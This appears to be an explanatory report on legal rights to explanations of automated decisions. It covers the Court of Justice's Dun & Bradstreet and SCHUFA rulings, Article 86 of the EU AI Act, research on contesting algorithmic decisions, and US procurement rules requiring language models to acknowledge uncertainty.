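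A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain facts about her. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently treated her as unable to pay for the contract.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must describe what caused the result. If there were two conflicting assessments, the firm had to explain how it reached the one that counted against her.

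The explanation also has to be short and clear enough for her to use. An expert appointed by the Austrian court said she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed her result.

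Firms can't refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can also check the firm's explanation, which CK could not have known was misleading from the score alone.

The ruling is hard to apply to a language model. A firm that calculates a score from a formula can find out exactly how the formula produced it. If a public body has a language model assess an application and then asks for its reasons, the model generates an explanation after the fact, which may not match how it reached the assessment. The public body might appear to comply by sending that explanation to the applicant, without telling her what was "actually applied".

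The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Some decisions that a person formally makes still count. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the same court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The right may therefore still apply when an official approves whatever the model suggests, but probably not when the official really weighs the advice.

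### Article 86 and its date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

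The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes areas such as employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. The list could cover a model that helps decide who gets a benefit, but it would not normally cover one that forecasts how a congestion charge will affect traffic, so the shopkeeper would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

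The right's start date is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026.

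However, the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that until December 2027 it has no "high-risk" system for Article 86 to cover. Before then, someone who wants an explanation of a fully automated decision would be safer relying on the GDPR.

### Whether an explanation shows that a decision was wrong

People usually want an explanation of a refusal so that they can get it reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the standard technical explanations rarely give people grounds for a reversal. Their argument concerns models that predict a fact, such as whether someone will repay a loan, from a fixed set of data.

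The Court of Justice suggested explaining a decision by stating what change would have altered the result. Such an explanation might show that the council's software refused a driver the discount but would have granted it to someone almost identical. If two people that similar should be treated alike, one of the two decisions is wrong. But the mistake might be granting the other person the discount, so the explanation doesn't show that the driver was wrongly refused.

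Sometimes it doesn't even show that. Two loan applicants may be identical except that one is 17 and the other is 18, and only the older one can legally borrow.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is a wrong entry in the person's data, such as the £52,000 income, if correcting it changes the result. Another is relevant information that the system did not use. For example, if software flags a student's work as cheating, she could produce her handwritten notes and early drafts.

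The remaining kind is disagreement between models. A developer can usually train many models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about one person. If the developer had no good reason to prefer the one it used, then:

chance that the decision is wrong ≥ the smaller of (share of models that grant, share that refuse)

Suppose that 70 of 100 such models refuse the discount and 30 grant it. If she should get it, 70 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 30 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, assuming her data are correct. That figure could support a review, but it would hardly prove that a refusal was wrong. Asking one language model the same question 100 times isn't an equivalent test, because all the answers come from the same training.

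Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about explanations of what would have changed the result. Being told "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough to demand a review, because the employer should not have used race. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence that should trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning the decision. A public body could reasonably apply the lower standard first and gather the rest of the evidence itself.

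It is hard to get the right explanation, because many statements of this kind can be true of one decision and the organisation chooses which to provide. The council could tell the driver that she would have qualified with £500 less income, without mentioning that she would also have qualified if she were a man. Checking for every kind of discrimination takes many tests, because a model may discriminate only against a combination of characteristics. With ten characteristics that each have two values, there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of them.

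Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The driver could change her sex or her postcode and see whether the answer changes. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, so that someone can find out whether a wrong entry affected the answer.

### What US agencies must ask vendors for

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, December 2025) made the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty a contractual one. It requires US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model must, among other things, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

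New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, and agencies should make the relevant terms a condition of eligibility and payment. If a vendor refuses to fix a breach, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum excludes national security systems, but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable.

But to prove a breach, the agency needs a test. The memorandum requires it to request four things from every vendor:

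1. A policy on acceptable uses.
2. A model, system or data card, which is a summary document that often includes benchmark scores.
3. Guidance for users, such as tutorials.
4. A way to report bad answers, for which a general inbox may be enough.

None of these has to include a calibration test, so the vendor of a badly overconfident model could still provide all four.

Agencies may request more, including the standing instructions on how the model should respond when information is incomplete or contradictory, and scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. These come closest to testing whether the model handles uncertainty well. But accuracy on ambiguous questions doesn't show whether the model is calibrated, and a model that adds "this is uncertain" to every answer might appear to satisfy the principle.

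The memorandum is much more specific about bias, for which it suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics. This focus is understandable because the memorandum implements an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". As a result, a vendor knows roughly how to show that its model is neutral but has little guidance on showing that claims the model rates as 70% likely are true about 70% of the time.

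### From acknowledged uncertainty to documented limitations

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, shows how one agency responded to the requirement.

The letter repeats the principle that models should acknowledge uncertainty, but the attached contract clause defines truth-seeking as the system being oriented toward factual and accurate outputs "with documented limitations". The contractor must describe where the system is less reliable and warn users about it.

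This moves the acknowledgement of uncertainty from the model's answer to the vendor's paperwork. A warning that "forecasts about local traffic may be unreliable" is useful but, like any blanket hedge, is limited because it is the same for every forecast.

In other respects, the Department of Energy requires more than the memorandum's minimum. Contractors must repeat their checks every year, fix systematic inaccuracies at no extra cost and give notice of important changes to the model. They must also keep accuracy and reliability results in areas relevant to the government's work. A contracting officer could ask for calibration results as part of these, but the clause doesn't require her to.

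It also says that AI outputs are "advisory only" and must not replace human judgement in government decisions with legal or significant effects. A contractor can't make an official spend an hour checking a draft, even if it avoids claiming that its product replaces officials.

The clause does not yet apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. The department's letter implementing the memorandum has no end date, so its version of the rule could stay in force after the memorandum expires.

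### When better explanations don't help

Even an accurate and clear explanation can be useless if the person who gets it can't act on it. In Australia, assessors visit older people who need help at home and enter details about them into a tool that determines their level of support. Under the scheme that began in November 2025, assessors could not override the tool's result, even when they thought it was wrong. A better explanation of the calculation would have helped assessors see a mistake, but they still could not have corrected it.

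South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays a few hundred rand a month to adults with little or no income. Automated checks of applicants' bank accounts could treat any money coming in as income, so a loan from a relative could disqualify someone. People who appealed couldn't submit new evidence, so even an applicant who knew which deposit had disqualified her couldn't show that it was a loan. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled against these rules, and the government sought to appeal.

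*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes eCAT, a program that disability examiners in the United States must use when they first decide a claim. The program takes them through a five-step assessment with set screens and required fields, then produces the official explanation of the decision, which judges later read as part of the record.

If the program makes a legally permitted line of reasoning hard to use, that reasoning won't appear in the explanation. A judge will then have no reason to ask why it is missing, and may assume the examiner considered and rejected it. Talbert argues that design choices like this can work as binding rules, and agencies should sometimes have to consult the public before making them.

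His example of a change to eCAT is only partly convincing. The agency altered the program so that examiners couldn't "inadvertently" base a decision on one particular rule, and this may simply have prevented mistakes. His immigration example is stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk assessment tool so that it could no longer recommend release, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

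Neither tool is a language model, but a language model that drafts officials' reasons could have the same effect and be harder to notice, because an examiner can at least see which fields are on the screen. If a council's drafting tool never mentions parking levies, officials will produce well-argued papers about congestion charges, and a judge who reads them won't be able to tell whether anyone considered parking levies.
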